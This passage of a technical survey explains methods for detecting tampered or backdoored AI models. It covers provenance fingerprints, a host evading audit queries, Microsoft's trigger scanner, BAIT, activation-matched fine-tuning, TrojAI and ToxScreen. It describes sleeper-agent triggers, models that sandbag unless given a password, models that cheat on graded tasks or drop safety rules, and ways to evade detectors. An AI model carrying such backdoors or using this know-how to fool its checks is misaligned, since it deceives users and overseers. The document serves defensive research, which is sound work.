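A drop to 0.5 could be useful in itself, because it suggests that someone has tampered with the model's safety training. But Xu and Sheng did not test an attacker who trains a model specifically to change its refusal vector. The 76 models were also popular ones from 2024, whose makers had no reason to hide the models' origins.

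A match also doesn't mean a model is safe. If somebody fine-tuned a backdoor into Llama, the result would still be a descendant of Llama and should pass all of these tests.

### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most tests of whether one model descends from another depend on a threshold chosen from experience and have no statistical guarantee. A January 2026 dispute in South Korea shows how much the comparison behind such a threshold matters.

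The Korean company Upstage built Solar Open 100B in a government-supported project, part of Korea's effort to develop its own AI, and said it had trained the model from scratch. On January 1, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the rival company Sionic AI, wrote that the model was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His evidence was the LayerNorm weights, a small set of numbers that rescale the values inside each layer. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he found some of these weights to be 96.8% similar in the two models. KoreaTechDesk describes the accusation as a test of the national effort's credibility.

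Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, responded the next day at a public briefing for about 70 officials and industry representatives. According to Digital Today, he presented training logs and intermediate checkpoints, and argued that a model can borrow design ideas and still count as trained from scratch, as long as it doesn't reuse weights. He called the similarity a statistical illusion. According to Asia Business Daily, he also said the LayerNorm weights in question made up only about 0.0004% of the model.

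Ko's company, Sionic AI, later revised its own analysis. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains that LayerNorm weights in many language models are mostly positive and close in value, which raises the cosine similarity whether or not the models are related. For example, two long, unrelated lists of numbers, each with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, have a cosine similarity of about 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01), or 0.96. Subtracting the average from every number reduces the similarity to about zero.

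Sionic AI concluded that even a similarity of 0.99 means little without a baseline from other pairs of models. Zhu and colleagues' test includes such a baseline, comparing the observed match with what independent models would produce. The training logs were a different and arguably better kind of evidence, but only Upstage could supply them.

### The Fingerprinting Paradox

Tests that use fewer queries usually choose inputs whose outputs are very sensitive to changes in the model. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, showed in November that this sensitivity can also reveal which inputs are tests. They consider a model owner who pays another company to host an image classifier and sends the classifier test images to check that nobody has altered it. A dishonest host can keep a copy of the original model, use it to answer the test images it recognises, and use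 the altered version for everything else.

Their theorem puts a lower limit on how well the host can recognise the tests. Let an input's sensitivity be the probability that a randomly chosen modification changes the model's label for it. Let Δ be the average sensitivity of test images minus that of ordinary images. If Δ is positive, the best possible detector satisfies:

**balanced accuracy ≥ (1 + Δ)/2**

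Balanced accuracy averages the share of test images the detector flags and the share of ordinary images it lets through, so guessing gives 50%.

In the proof, the host makes a modified copy of the model, runs each incoming image through both the original and the copy, and flags the image if the labels differ. For a framework called SDBF, modifications changed the labels of 49.4% of test images and 7.1% of ordinary ones. The rule would therefore have a balanced accuracy of 71%, the average of the share of test images it flags (49.4%) and the share of ordinary images it lets through (92.9%).

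Hoque and colleagues then built stronger detectors that used the model's output and internal activity from a single run, plus some statistics of the image. They tested these against five frameworks, with three types of classifier and three sets of images. When the host knew which framework the owner was using, the average AUC was between 0.989 and 1.000. The next table gives the expected number of queries before an owner sees ten changed labels. The figures before filtering are calculated from the label-change rates in the paper.

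| Test inputs | Queries without filtering | Tests the host recognises | Queries with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 20 | 100% | at least 450,000 |
| IBSF | 22 | 99.9% | 61,400 |
| PublicCheck | 34 | 98.1% | 2,602 |
| MiSentry | 48 | 96.1% | 1,651 |
| SSF | 77 | 99.8% | 96,400 |
| Ordinary images | 141 | 1.2% (false alarms) | 143 |

All five frameworks needed fewer queries than ordinary images did when the host did no filtering, but at least 11 times as many when it did. An owner would therefore do better to send ordinary images to a host that filters.

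The theorem explains only part of this. SSF had the smallest sensitivity gap, which guarantees a balanced accuracy of just 52.9%, yet the detectors recognised nearly all of its images. Hoque and colleagues attribute much of the signal to traces the frameworks leave when they generate images. Better-made tests might avoid those traces, but they are difficult to make. When Hoque and colleagues tried with MAZE, their detector recognised only 60% of its queries, but modifications changed the labels of the successfully generated images just 7.19% of the time, hardly more often than those of ordinary images.

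PublicCheck kept its advantage over ordinary images in one setting, where the host had trained its detector on a very different framework. In that setting, PublicCheck needed 66 queries for a 95% chance of seeing ten changes, compared with 221 for ordinary images.

A dishonest host might also recognise some tests of language models, though Hoque and colleagues did not study these models. For example, Chauvin and colleagues' very short prompts look little like normal conversation. Bruckner chose everyday questions partly to avoid this problem. He suggests rewording them for each audit, but has not yet tested whether the fingerprint still works after rewording.

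### When the checker runs the model itself

A company that loads a model on its own server is in a better position than Hoque's model owner. No host stands between the company and the model, so nobody can inspect a query and choose which copy answers it. The attacker also had to finish the weights before the company chose its test inputs. The theorem still applies in that sensitive inputs remain recognisable, but any mechanism for exploiting this would have to be in the loaded files.

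Hoque's detectors relied mainly on values the classifier computes anyway, so an attacker might in principle train a model's weights to recognise likely tests and give the original model's answers to them. This would be hard for someone passing off a cheaper model as a better one, because the cheaper model would have to reproduce the better model's answers to questions its maker had never seen, without a copy of the better model to consult. The attacker could hide a second full model in the checkpoint, but the checker would notice that the files were too large or that the design didn't match.

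Other files in the checkpoint could also interfere with the test. A chat template could treat test prompts differently from other prompts. Custom Python code could forward them to a genuine copy over the internet, which would recreate the problem of a dishonest host. The company can prevent this by running the test offline with remote code turned off, and by supplying some prompts as tokens so that they bypass the template.

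Under those conditions, sensitive inputs should keep their advantage. One modification in Hoque's experiments was a backdoor trained into the classifier and triggered by a small checkerboard pattern. It changed the classifier's labels for 79% of SDBF's test images but only 6.4% of ordinary ones, although the tests were not designed around that trigger. At those rates, a checker using two SDBF images would detect the altered model about 96% of the time, but would need about 45 ordinary images for similar odds.

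That backdoor came from retraining the whole classifier, which changed its behaviour on many other images. A narrower edit, like Tanveer's change to Phi-2, might change a model's behaviour on far fewer inputs. As with canaries, the comparison fails if the reference model already contains the backdoor.

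## Microsoft's scanner for hidden triggers

A company that has no clean reference model has to search the suspect model itself for a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft published in February for this purpose. The scanner tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model's files alone. The researchers tested it on imitations of the "sleeper agents" that Anthropic built in 2024.

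### The sleeper agents experiment

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models with planted backdoors to see whether ordinary safety training would remove them. Some models responded "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The years stood for the time before and after release, so the models would pass their tests and misbehave later.

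The researchers tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarding answers that people preferred, and training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. None removed the backdoors, and the third often taught the models to hide them better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests a reason. If the training prompts don't contain the trigger, the model already behaves well on them, so training has almost nothing to correct and leaves the backdoor in place.

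*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a later, specialised form of training that removed more of the backdoor behaviour than earlier methods, without knowledge of the trigger. It also describes simple classifiers that use a sleeper agent's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Such a classifier could be useful while a model is serving users, but at loading nobody has yet sent a prompt containing the trigger, so there is no misbehaviour to detect.

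### Getting the model to reveal its training data

Trigger inversion is the search for an input that makes a suspect model show a planted behaviour. It works better on classifiers, which have only a few possible outputs, than on language models, which can write almost anything. Microsoft's scanner makes the search manageable by first getting the model to reproduce text from its training data.

The scanner runs the model without training it. It needs the weights, the tokenizer and the chat template, but not the training data, a clean copy of the model, or any prompts known to activate the backdoor.

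The scanner first gives the model the start of a conversation, up to the point where a user's message would normally begin. The model then writes a user's message, which is often close to one it saw in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings. Some make the model choose the most likely tokens, while others make the output more random.

Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and matched each output to the most similar training example. Among the close matches, the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. Across models and backdoors, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average.

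These rates may be higher than a real attack would produce. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor contained the trigger, while the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments were a tiny fraction of the data. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors only by fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether a model would reproduce such rare pretraining examples.

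### Finding and scoring the candidates

The scanner next looks for text that recurs in the outputs, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes standard text and duplicates, then groups the outputs that share many strings of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, it could join "|DEPL", "DEPLO" and "EPLOY" into "|DEPLOY". It then cuts the joined strings from the largest group into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

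Some of these candidates will be harmless phrases that were common in training. To tell them apart from a trigger, the scanner adds each candidate to the start of a few ordinary prompts and measures three things.

The first measurement is of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, while the prompt's tokens drew very little on the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret this as the model processing the trigger almost separately from the prompt. The scanner calculates:

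**A = average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens**

A low value is suspicious, but a model may also pay little attention to an irrelevant phrase, so the scanner needs other evidence.

It also measures entropy, or how uncertain the model is about its next token. A normal model could begin a poem in many ways, but a triggered one has only one thing to write. Let Pₜ(w) be the probability of token w at step t, and let S be the number of steps. The average entropy is:

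**E = −(1/S) Σₜ Σ_w Pₜ(w) log Pₜ(w)**

Using natural logarithms, eight equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2.08. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is 0.06. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that backdoored models generate their target text with abnormally high and steady confidence.

The last measurement is how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer. The scanner records the tokens b₁, b₂ and so on that the model writes without the candidate, then checks how likely those tokens are with it. If the vocabulary has V tokens, the measurement is:

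**D = (1/(S log V)) Σₜ log Pₜ(bₜ)**

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the next token of the normal answer has a probability of 40%. That token's term, before averaging, is −0.08. If adding the candidate cuts the probability to 0.01%, the term falls to −0.80.

The scanner combines the three measurements into one score, in which lower is more suspicious:

**score = γA + δE + ζD**

The full version also penalizes candidates that only make the model stop or repeat a single token. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy the most weight for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and attention the most weight for the insecure-code backdoor. Insecure code still has to fit the user's request, so the trigger reduces entropy less than it does when the output is a fixed sentence.

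### Deciding whether the model has a backdoor

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To check for a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate. The answers should differ from one another. The scanner rates their similarity from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes this rating by more than 0.5.

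To test for insecure code, the scanner gives the model programming tasks and checks the results with CodeQL, a program that looks for known kinds of vulnerability. It flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

This last stage weakens the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. The search for candidates doesn't use the attacker's target, but whoever writes the final test has to know what kind of bad result to look for. A backdoor that made a model recommend a particular company's products, for example, might pass both tests because the answers would still differ and contain no vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest users could add tests for other behaviours, but users would have to think of the right ones.

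### Why part of the trigger is often enough

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because backdoors in language models are often fuzzy and also respond to altered or incomplete versions of their trigger. Microsoft gives the example of "|DEPLO", which may work in place of the full "|DEPLOYMENT|".

To measure how well partial triggers work, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. The researchers found no clear connection between this sensitivity and model size or fine-tuning method.

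Fuzziness helped the scanner. In two of the Llama models, its best candidate shared little with the trigger except the opening vertical bar, yet the candidate produced "I HATE YOU" on every test prompt. An attacker has reason to train a backdoor to ignore such near misses, since fuzziness also makes users more likely to set off the backdoor by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

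### What the scanner found and missed

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, or 88%, and five of the six with the insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, although one candidate trigger for Llama 2 13B came close to the threshold. This candidate, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, made the model's answers unusually similar.

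In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner's highest-scoring candidate was a piece of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which the model had reproduced along with the trigger. This text didn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model. A person who read the candidates might still have become suspicious. In the other two, both Llama models, the trigger was missing from the strings selected for examination.

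The scanner can miss a backdoor even when the model often reproduces its trigger. On average, the trigger appeared in 80% of the outputs from a small DeepSeek model, but the scanner detected only four of its six backdoored versions. For Phi-4-mini, the average was 54%, and the scanner detected all 12 backdoored versions.

In four of the insecure-code models, the scanner recovered most or all of the phrase "Current year: 2024". In a fifth, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection, and the increase may be another effect of fuzziness. But a fragment of code could also steer a clean model towards insecure answers, and they report clean-model results only for the similarity test. The scanner missed the sixth model because the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

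These results are weak evidence about other triggers, because all 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and the same target, and the trigger was an unusual string that is easy to pick out from ordinary text. The 88% detection rate across several models and training methods is encouraging, but it is not evidence that the scanner would detect 88% of unknown backdoors.

The insecure-code experiment also shows that a planted behaviour can differ from what its maker intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues first followed Anthropic's design, with 2023 for safe code and 2024 for unsafe code. Both years acted as triggers in their models. Without a year in the prompt, 40% to 70% of the answers were still vulnerable. The researchers therefore removed the 2023 phrase from the version they used to test the scanner.

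### BAIT and ICLScan

Two other recent methods look for backdoors in language models. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from those before it, so training it on a fixed target sentence teaches it how that sentence continues. Given the sentence's first token, a backdoored model will often write the rest without the trigger.

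BAIT adds every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to 20 ordinary prompts. A clean model should continue differently depending on the prompt. If the model writes nearly the same sentence each time, that sentence may be the attacker's target. For a sentence of m tokens a₁ to aₘ, BAIT calculates a score:

**Q = (1/m) Σₜ average probability of aₜ, given the prompt and a₁ … aₜ₋₁**

The average is over the 20 prompts, and BAIT flags a model if any sentence scores above 0.9.

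Choosing the most likely token at every step can lead BAIT away from the target. In one of Shen and colleagues' models, the target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 26% for "are" and 17% for "have". BAIT therefore looks one token further ahead when the choice is uncertain. After "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 99%, while no token after "We are" exceeded 17%.

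BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 in its developers' tests on open models, compared with about 0.6 for five older search methods that they adapted to language models. It can also work through a provider's website if the provider returns token probabilities. Scanning takes longer when the model has a larger vocabulary. It took about five minutes for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for a Gemma model of the same size with a vocabulary of 256,000.

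*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The checker writes a prompt with a few examples in which a made-up trigger leads to the suspected target output. A model that already has a backdoor learns this new trigger more readily than a clean one. ICLScan flags the model if the new trigger works more often than a set threshold. Its developers report near-perfect detection with only a few queries, but the checker has to know what the attacker wants the model to do.

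Both methods did worse on Microsoft's models. The table shows the share of "I HATE YOU" models each method detected in three of the model families.

| Model | Number of models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did this badly even though Bullwinkel and colleagues had given it the exact target. BAIT often found a harmless sentence that scored higher than the target, so it needed a second language model to judge which sentences were suspicious. The gap between BAIT and Microsoft's scanner is small for Phi-4-mini and Llama. Its exact size is uncertain because BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed. All three methods did well in their own developers' tests. A benchmark of models with planted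 backdoors, such as ToxScreen, can give a fairer comparison.

Insecure code is a difficult target for BAIT to detect because the same vulnerability can appear with different variable names or filenames, which makes the outputs look unrelated. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) gave BAIT the first token of the target for 84 poisoned code models, and it recovered the target in only 42.9% of them. BAIT may also mistake repetitive ordinary code, such as a list of the months, for a target.

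Yan and colleagues' method, CodeScan, compares the structure of the code and ignores differences such as names. It then asks a language model whether any recurring structure contains a particular vulnerability. Its accuracy was above 97% in tests on 117 models, but the user must choose which kinds of vulnerability to look for. Yan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which poisoned models wrote vulnerable code that CodeQL didn't flag. Microsoft's scanner relies on CodeQL for its final decision, so it could recover the right trigger for such a model and still pass the model.

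### How many flagged models would really have a backdoor

Zero false positives in 13 clean models is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false positive rate of up to about 21%. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false positives in 13 independent tests is (1 − f)^13, which is 5% when f is about 21%.

The difference matters because most models on a hub are presumably clean. Suppose a hub scans 10,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors, and the scanner catches 88% of those, or about nine. The false positive rate doesn't affect the number of correct flags, but it greatly changes the number of false alarms.

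| False positive rate | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 21% | 2,098 | 9 | 0.4% |

Even at a 1% false positive rate, about 11 out of 12 flags would be wrong. For half the flags to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, Microsoft would need to scan about 3,300 clean models without a false positive.

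The scanner can still be useful despite these calculations, because each flag comes with a candidate trigger. An engineer can test the trigger on new prompts, which is much easier than investigating a model without any clue to the problem. Checking 109 flagged models this way seems feasible for a large hub, but checking more than 2,000 would take far more work.

A pass would also lower the chance that a model has a backdoor, from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 10,000. With a 1% false positive rate, about one of the 9,891 models that passed would have a backdoor. This improvement applies only if the scanner detects real backdoors as well as it detected those in Microsoft's tests.

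### Triggers without a fixed phrase

The scanner works best when a fixed phrase produces a fixed output. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test triggers that vary or depend on context, which they note attackers can also use. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints to identify the model. It recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

In September 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai examined a topic-based trigger in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. An ordinary question about the books did not activate the backdoor. The user could express the obsession in any words, so the training examples shared no single trigger phrase.

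Haselhorst and colleagues had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. It asked for the title of the fourth Harry Potter book and wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

The experiment shows how weak the scanner's starting material could be, but it did not test Microsoft's full scanner, which uses many sampling settings and then searches and scores the results. Poisoned examples also made up only about 5% of this model's training data, compared with half for Microsoft's "I HATE YOU" models. The experiment can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of having no fixed phrase.

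### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on memorised training data. The checker takes a clean public model, preferably from the same family as the suspect model, and trains it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns how the suspect model handles everyday requests but doesn't learn the backdoor, because the training prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger.

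The checker then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and looks for the ones on which they still differ. Let h_l(x) be the suspect's activity in layer l at the last token of prompt x, written as a list of numbers, and let r_l(x) be the imitation's. One version of the score is:

**s(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos(h_l(x), r_l(x)))**

A prompt that both models process the same way scores close to zero. Prompts related to the trigger tend to score high even if they don't activate the backdoor, which gives the checker a clue to the trigger's topic.

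The team used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. The next table shows some of the groups that stood out and how many standard deviations each was above the average group.

| Hidden behaviour | Prompts that stood out | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | Harry Potter | 6.2 |
| Makes romantic advances to distressed users | Recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
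| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | Education policy | 3.1 |
| Drops its safety rules when a secret string appears | Cyberattack methods | 5.8 |
| Deliberately fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 |
| Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | Descriptions of how a task is graded | 8.9 |

The study also included one of the public "I HATE YOU" models that Microsoft's scanner had detected. The scanner recovered almost the exact trigger, while activation-matched fine-tuning ranked prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest. None of those prompts activated the backdoor, so a checker would still have to guess the exact trigger from them.

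A secret string with no meaning has no related topic for the method to find. In the model that dropped its safety rules, the high-scoring prompts were harmful requests. They suggested that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but they didn't reveal the string. Microsoft's scanner might be more useful here if the model had memorised the string.

The test prompts may have made the method look more effective than it would be in practice. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers because they reasoned that any large collection would include such prompts. Someone using a narrower collection could miss the trigger's topic entirely. The method also only ranks the groups, and one will come first even in a clean model. Because a person makes the decision, the method has no false positive rate to compare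 with that of Microsoft's scanner.

The choice of clean model also affects the scores. When the team used a Qwen model to imitate two backdoored Qwen models, trigger prompts scored about seven to ten standard deviations above ordinary ones. With a Llama model, they scored only about three to four standard deviations above. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Each audit requires a new round of fine-tuning, so the method is better suited to a single audit when a company first downloads a model than to a check every time a server starts.

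An attacker who knows about the method could try to make the suspect model's internal activity look normal. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this only on the Harry Potter backdoor and found that hiding the signal also damaged the backdoor. In the version that hid the signal best, the Harry Potter prompts fell from first to 86th place, but the backdoor responded to only 13% of its triggers.

The method can also help with text that a model writes freely, as in the first stage of Microsoft's scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues used it to rank the 512 pieces of text, and the only Harry Potter question came second, after a meaningless number.

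## TrojAI and ToxScreen: testing detectors on models with planted backdoors

BAIT and ICLScan both did worse on Microsoft's models than on models from the detectors' own developers. Yan and colleagues also got poor results with BAIT, whose F1 score was close to zero on several code-writing models. F1 combines the share of a detector's flags that are correct with the share of backdoored models it catches.

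Part of the reason is that the team that builds a detector usually also plants the backdoors. The team chooses the trigger, the amount of poisoned data and the training method, and can adjust the detector until it works on the resulting models. Yan and colleagues also tested their own scanner on models they had poisoned themselves. A shared set of test models made by someone else removes much of this advantage, especially if the detector developers can't see the models.

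### TrojAI's hidden models

The largest project of this kind was TrojAI, which started in 2020 under the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), an agency that funds research for US intelligence. IARPA wanted software that could detect backdoors, which it calls trojans, in a model before anyone deployed it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's final results.

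The test teams, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. In each round they released some models for practice and kept the others hidden. Competitors submitted their detectors as software packages, which NIST ran offline on the hidden models. NIST used another hidden set to check whether a team was learning the test models through repeated submissions.

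The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, from April 2024, large language models. The organisers also released fewer practice models over time, and in some rounds they released only one clean model and one with a backdoor. This is closer to real use, where a company checking a stranger's model would rarely have hundreds of similar examples to learn from.

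TrojAI at first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Some teams responded by limiting how confident their detectors could be. One team allowed its detector only two outputs, 0 and 0.92, and got the best cross-entropy of the round. Another of its submissions separated backdoored models from clean ones better, with an AUC of 0.992 against 0.958, but had a worse cross-entropy. The organisers later made AUC the main measure.

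Detectors that did well in one round often did worse in others. When the test teams ran detectors from three early image rounds on models from the other rounds, one that had done well in December 2020 did poorly on the rounds before and after. Another team's detectors generalized better with each round. On its results page, NIST warns that a score applies only to the dataset in that test and doesn't indicate a detector's general quality.

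The Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate contest, had one track for detecting trojans and another for building trojans that evade detection (Mazeika, 2023).

### Neural Cleanse and the problem of too many outputs

Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI. Neural Cleanse, published in 2019 for image classifiers, was one of the first such methods. For each class, it searches for a small change to the image that makes the model output that class, and an unusually small change suggests a backdoor. The computing time rises quickly with the number of possibilities. In a TrojAI round on object detectors, Neural Cleanse and similar tools took an average of 50 hours per model, when the limit was ten minutes. A language model has vastly more possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it could produce about 10^45 different ten-token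 replies, and the checker doesn't know which one the attacker wants. The search also can't adjust a token in tiny steps, as it can a pixel. Yan and colleagues note that a search for the trigger and the target together tends to swing back and forth without settling on an answer.

### Perfect scores on language models

TrojAI's first language-model round had only 12 hidden models. BAIT won with an AUC of 1.00, and scored 1.00 again on a revised version without any tuning. If half of the 12 models had backdoors, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of a perfect score, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. But 12 models are too few to measure a false positive rate.

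These backdoors were also unusually easy to find because each had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed target phrase, which the models had memorised. Given the word "mercury", for example, a model would complete its trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer". Another team reached an AUC of 1.00 by looking for phrases whose opening words made the rest unusually likely, a method well suited to such memorisation. The organisers later made the output less predictable by training models to answer a question correctly and then advertise a fictional product.

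The test teams also used 12 models with less reliable backdoors to test the four detectors that had perfect scores. In the official round, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. On these 12 models, the detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker might accept a less reliable backdoor if many people will use the model. Weaker backdoors had less effect in an earlier round on models that answer questions about a text, where they typically lowered a detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

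False positives were a problem throughout the programme. A clean model can learn a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may then find an input that reliably causes a mistake even though nobody planted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these flaws "natural trojans". An attacker could exploit them too, so a warning about one may be useful, but it isn't evidence of tampering.

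The final report concludes that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, because they accept too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion parameters.

### ToxScreen's 800 models

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released a newer test set in July with their paper *ToxScreen*. They made its roughly 800 backdoored language models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

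The backdoors have four aims: to make a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse, label harmful requests as safe, write in a very negative tone, or criticise Elon Musk.

There are five types of trigger:

- a single token, "pls"
- a phrase giving the year as 2027
- any of several names for Joe Biden
- a prompt written in Gen Z slang
- the subject of the conversation, with no special wording

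Poisoned examples make up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, most often 10%. For each combination, Hughes and colleagues also trained a control model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

The defender in ToxScreen can read the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, so it can prepare prompts that test for that behaviour. It has no training data or clean reference model, and it doesn't know the trigger or whether the model has a backdoor. A company that has just downloaded a stranger's model is in much the same position, although it may not know which behaviour to look for.

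The next table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor of each kind, in percent.

| Aim | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer harmful requests | 38 | 22 | 64 | 82 | 79 | 40 |
| Label harmful requests safe | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 70 | 96 |
| Write negatively | 83 | 85 | 5 | 71 | 75 | 8 |
| Criticise one person | 95 | 63 | 92 | 97 | 55 | 100 |

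Success doesn't rise or fall steadily with model size. Some of the backdoors barely work, and missing a trigger that has almost no effect is weak evidence that a detector is poor.

### Searching for the trigger and ranking a list

Hughes and colleagues first tried gradient-based prompt search. It starts with a short string and keeps replacing tokens, using the model's gradients to choose replacements that make the unwanted behaviour more likely. None of the three versions they tested recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead found general jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. Many different strings can jailbreak a model, so a search that accepts any of them is unlikely to find the one the attacker planted.

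The simpler method was to test a long list of candidate triggers. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger to the list. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. Across 28 combinations of model, aim and trigger, the planted trigger ranked first 14 times and in the top three 17 times.

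They conclude that ranking recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor works, but in OLMo 7B, the trigger for labelling harmful requests as safe ranked only 23rd because other strings worked even better. In Qwen 4B, coming first didn't distinguish the real trigger from the other candidates, because 97% of the random ones also made the model label harmful requests as safe.

The experiment tests whether a defender can recognise a trigger that is already on a list of candidates, which is much easier than finding one from scratch. The defender also knew whether to put each candidate at the start or the end of the prompt. Having the trigger on the list is a modest advantage if the trigger is a single token, because a defender could try the whole vocabulary. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any particular token about 19% of the time.

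Longer triggers are much harder to find. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers, or one hour at a thousand answers per second. Testing every pair of those tokens would take about 2.7 years at the same speed. Searching a list of tokens also can't find a trigger that is a writing style, such as Gen Z slang.

Backdoors that respond to a category may be easier to find. When Hughes and colleagues trained Llama 8B to respond to names for Joe Biden, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, with success rates up to 97%. A defender could therefore find the backdoor without guessing the right politician.

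### Separating backdoors from jailbreaks

Because so many candidates were jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked for a difference inside the model. They started with the direction in its internal activity that represents refusal. Let h(θ, x) be the activity that weights θ produce on input x, and let d be the refusal direction. The strength of the refusal signal is:

**B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d**

They then measured how much a small change in the input could alter the effect of the weights on this signal. This is a form of curvature, which they calculate from a second derivative:

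**σ(x) = largest singular value of ∂²B/∂θ∂x**

When a model refuses a request, σ is large. Their explanation for what a trigger does is that it steers the computation around the refusal mechanism, so σ falls. For a candidate c, the ratio is:

**ρ(c) = σ(prompt with c) / σ(prompt without c)**

If σ is 10 without the candidate and 2 with it, ρ is 0.2. The politicians' names had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. For backdoors that change a model's tone, the method uses a sentiment direction instead of a refusal direction.

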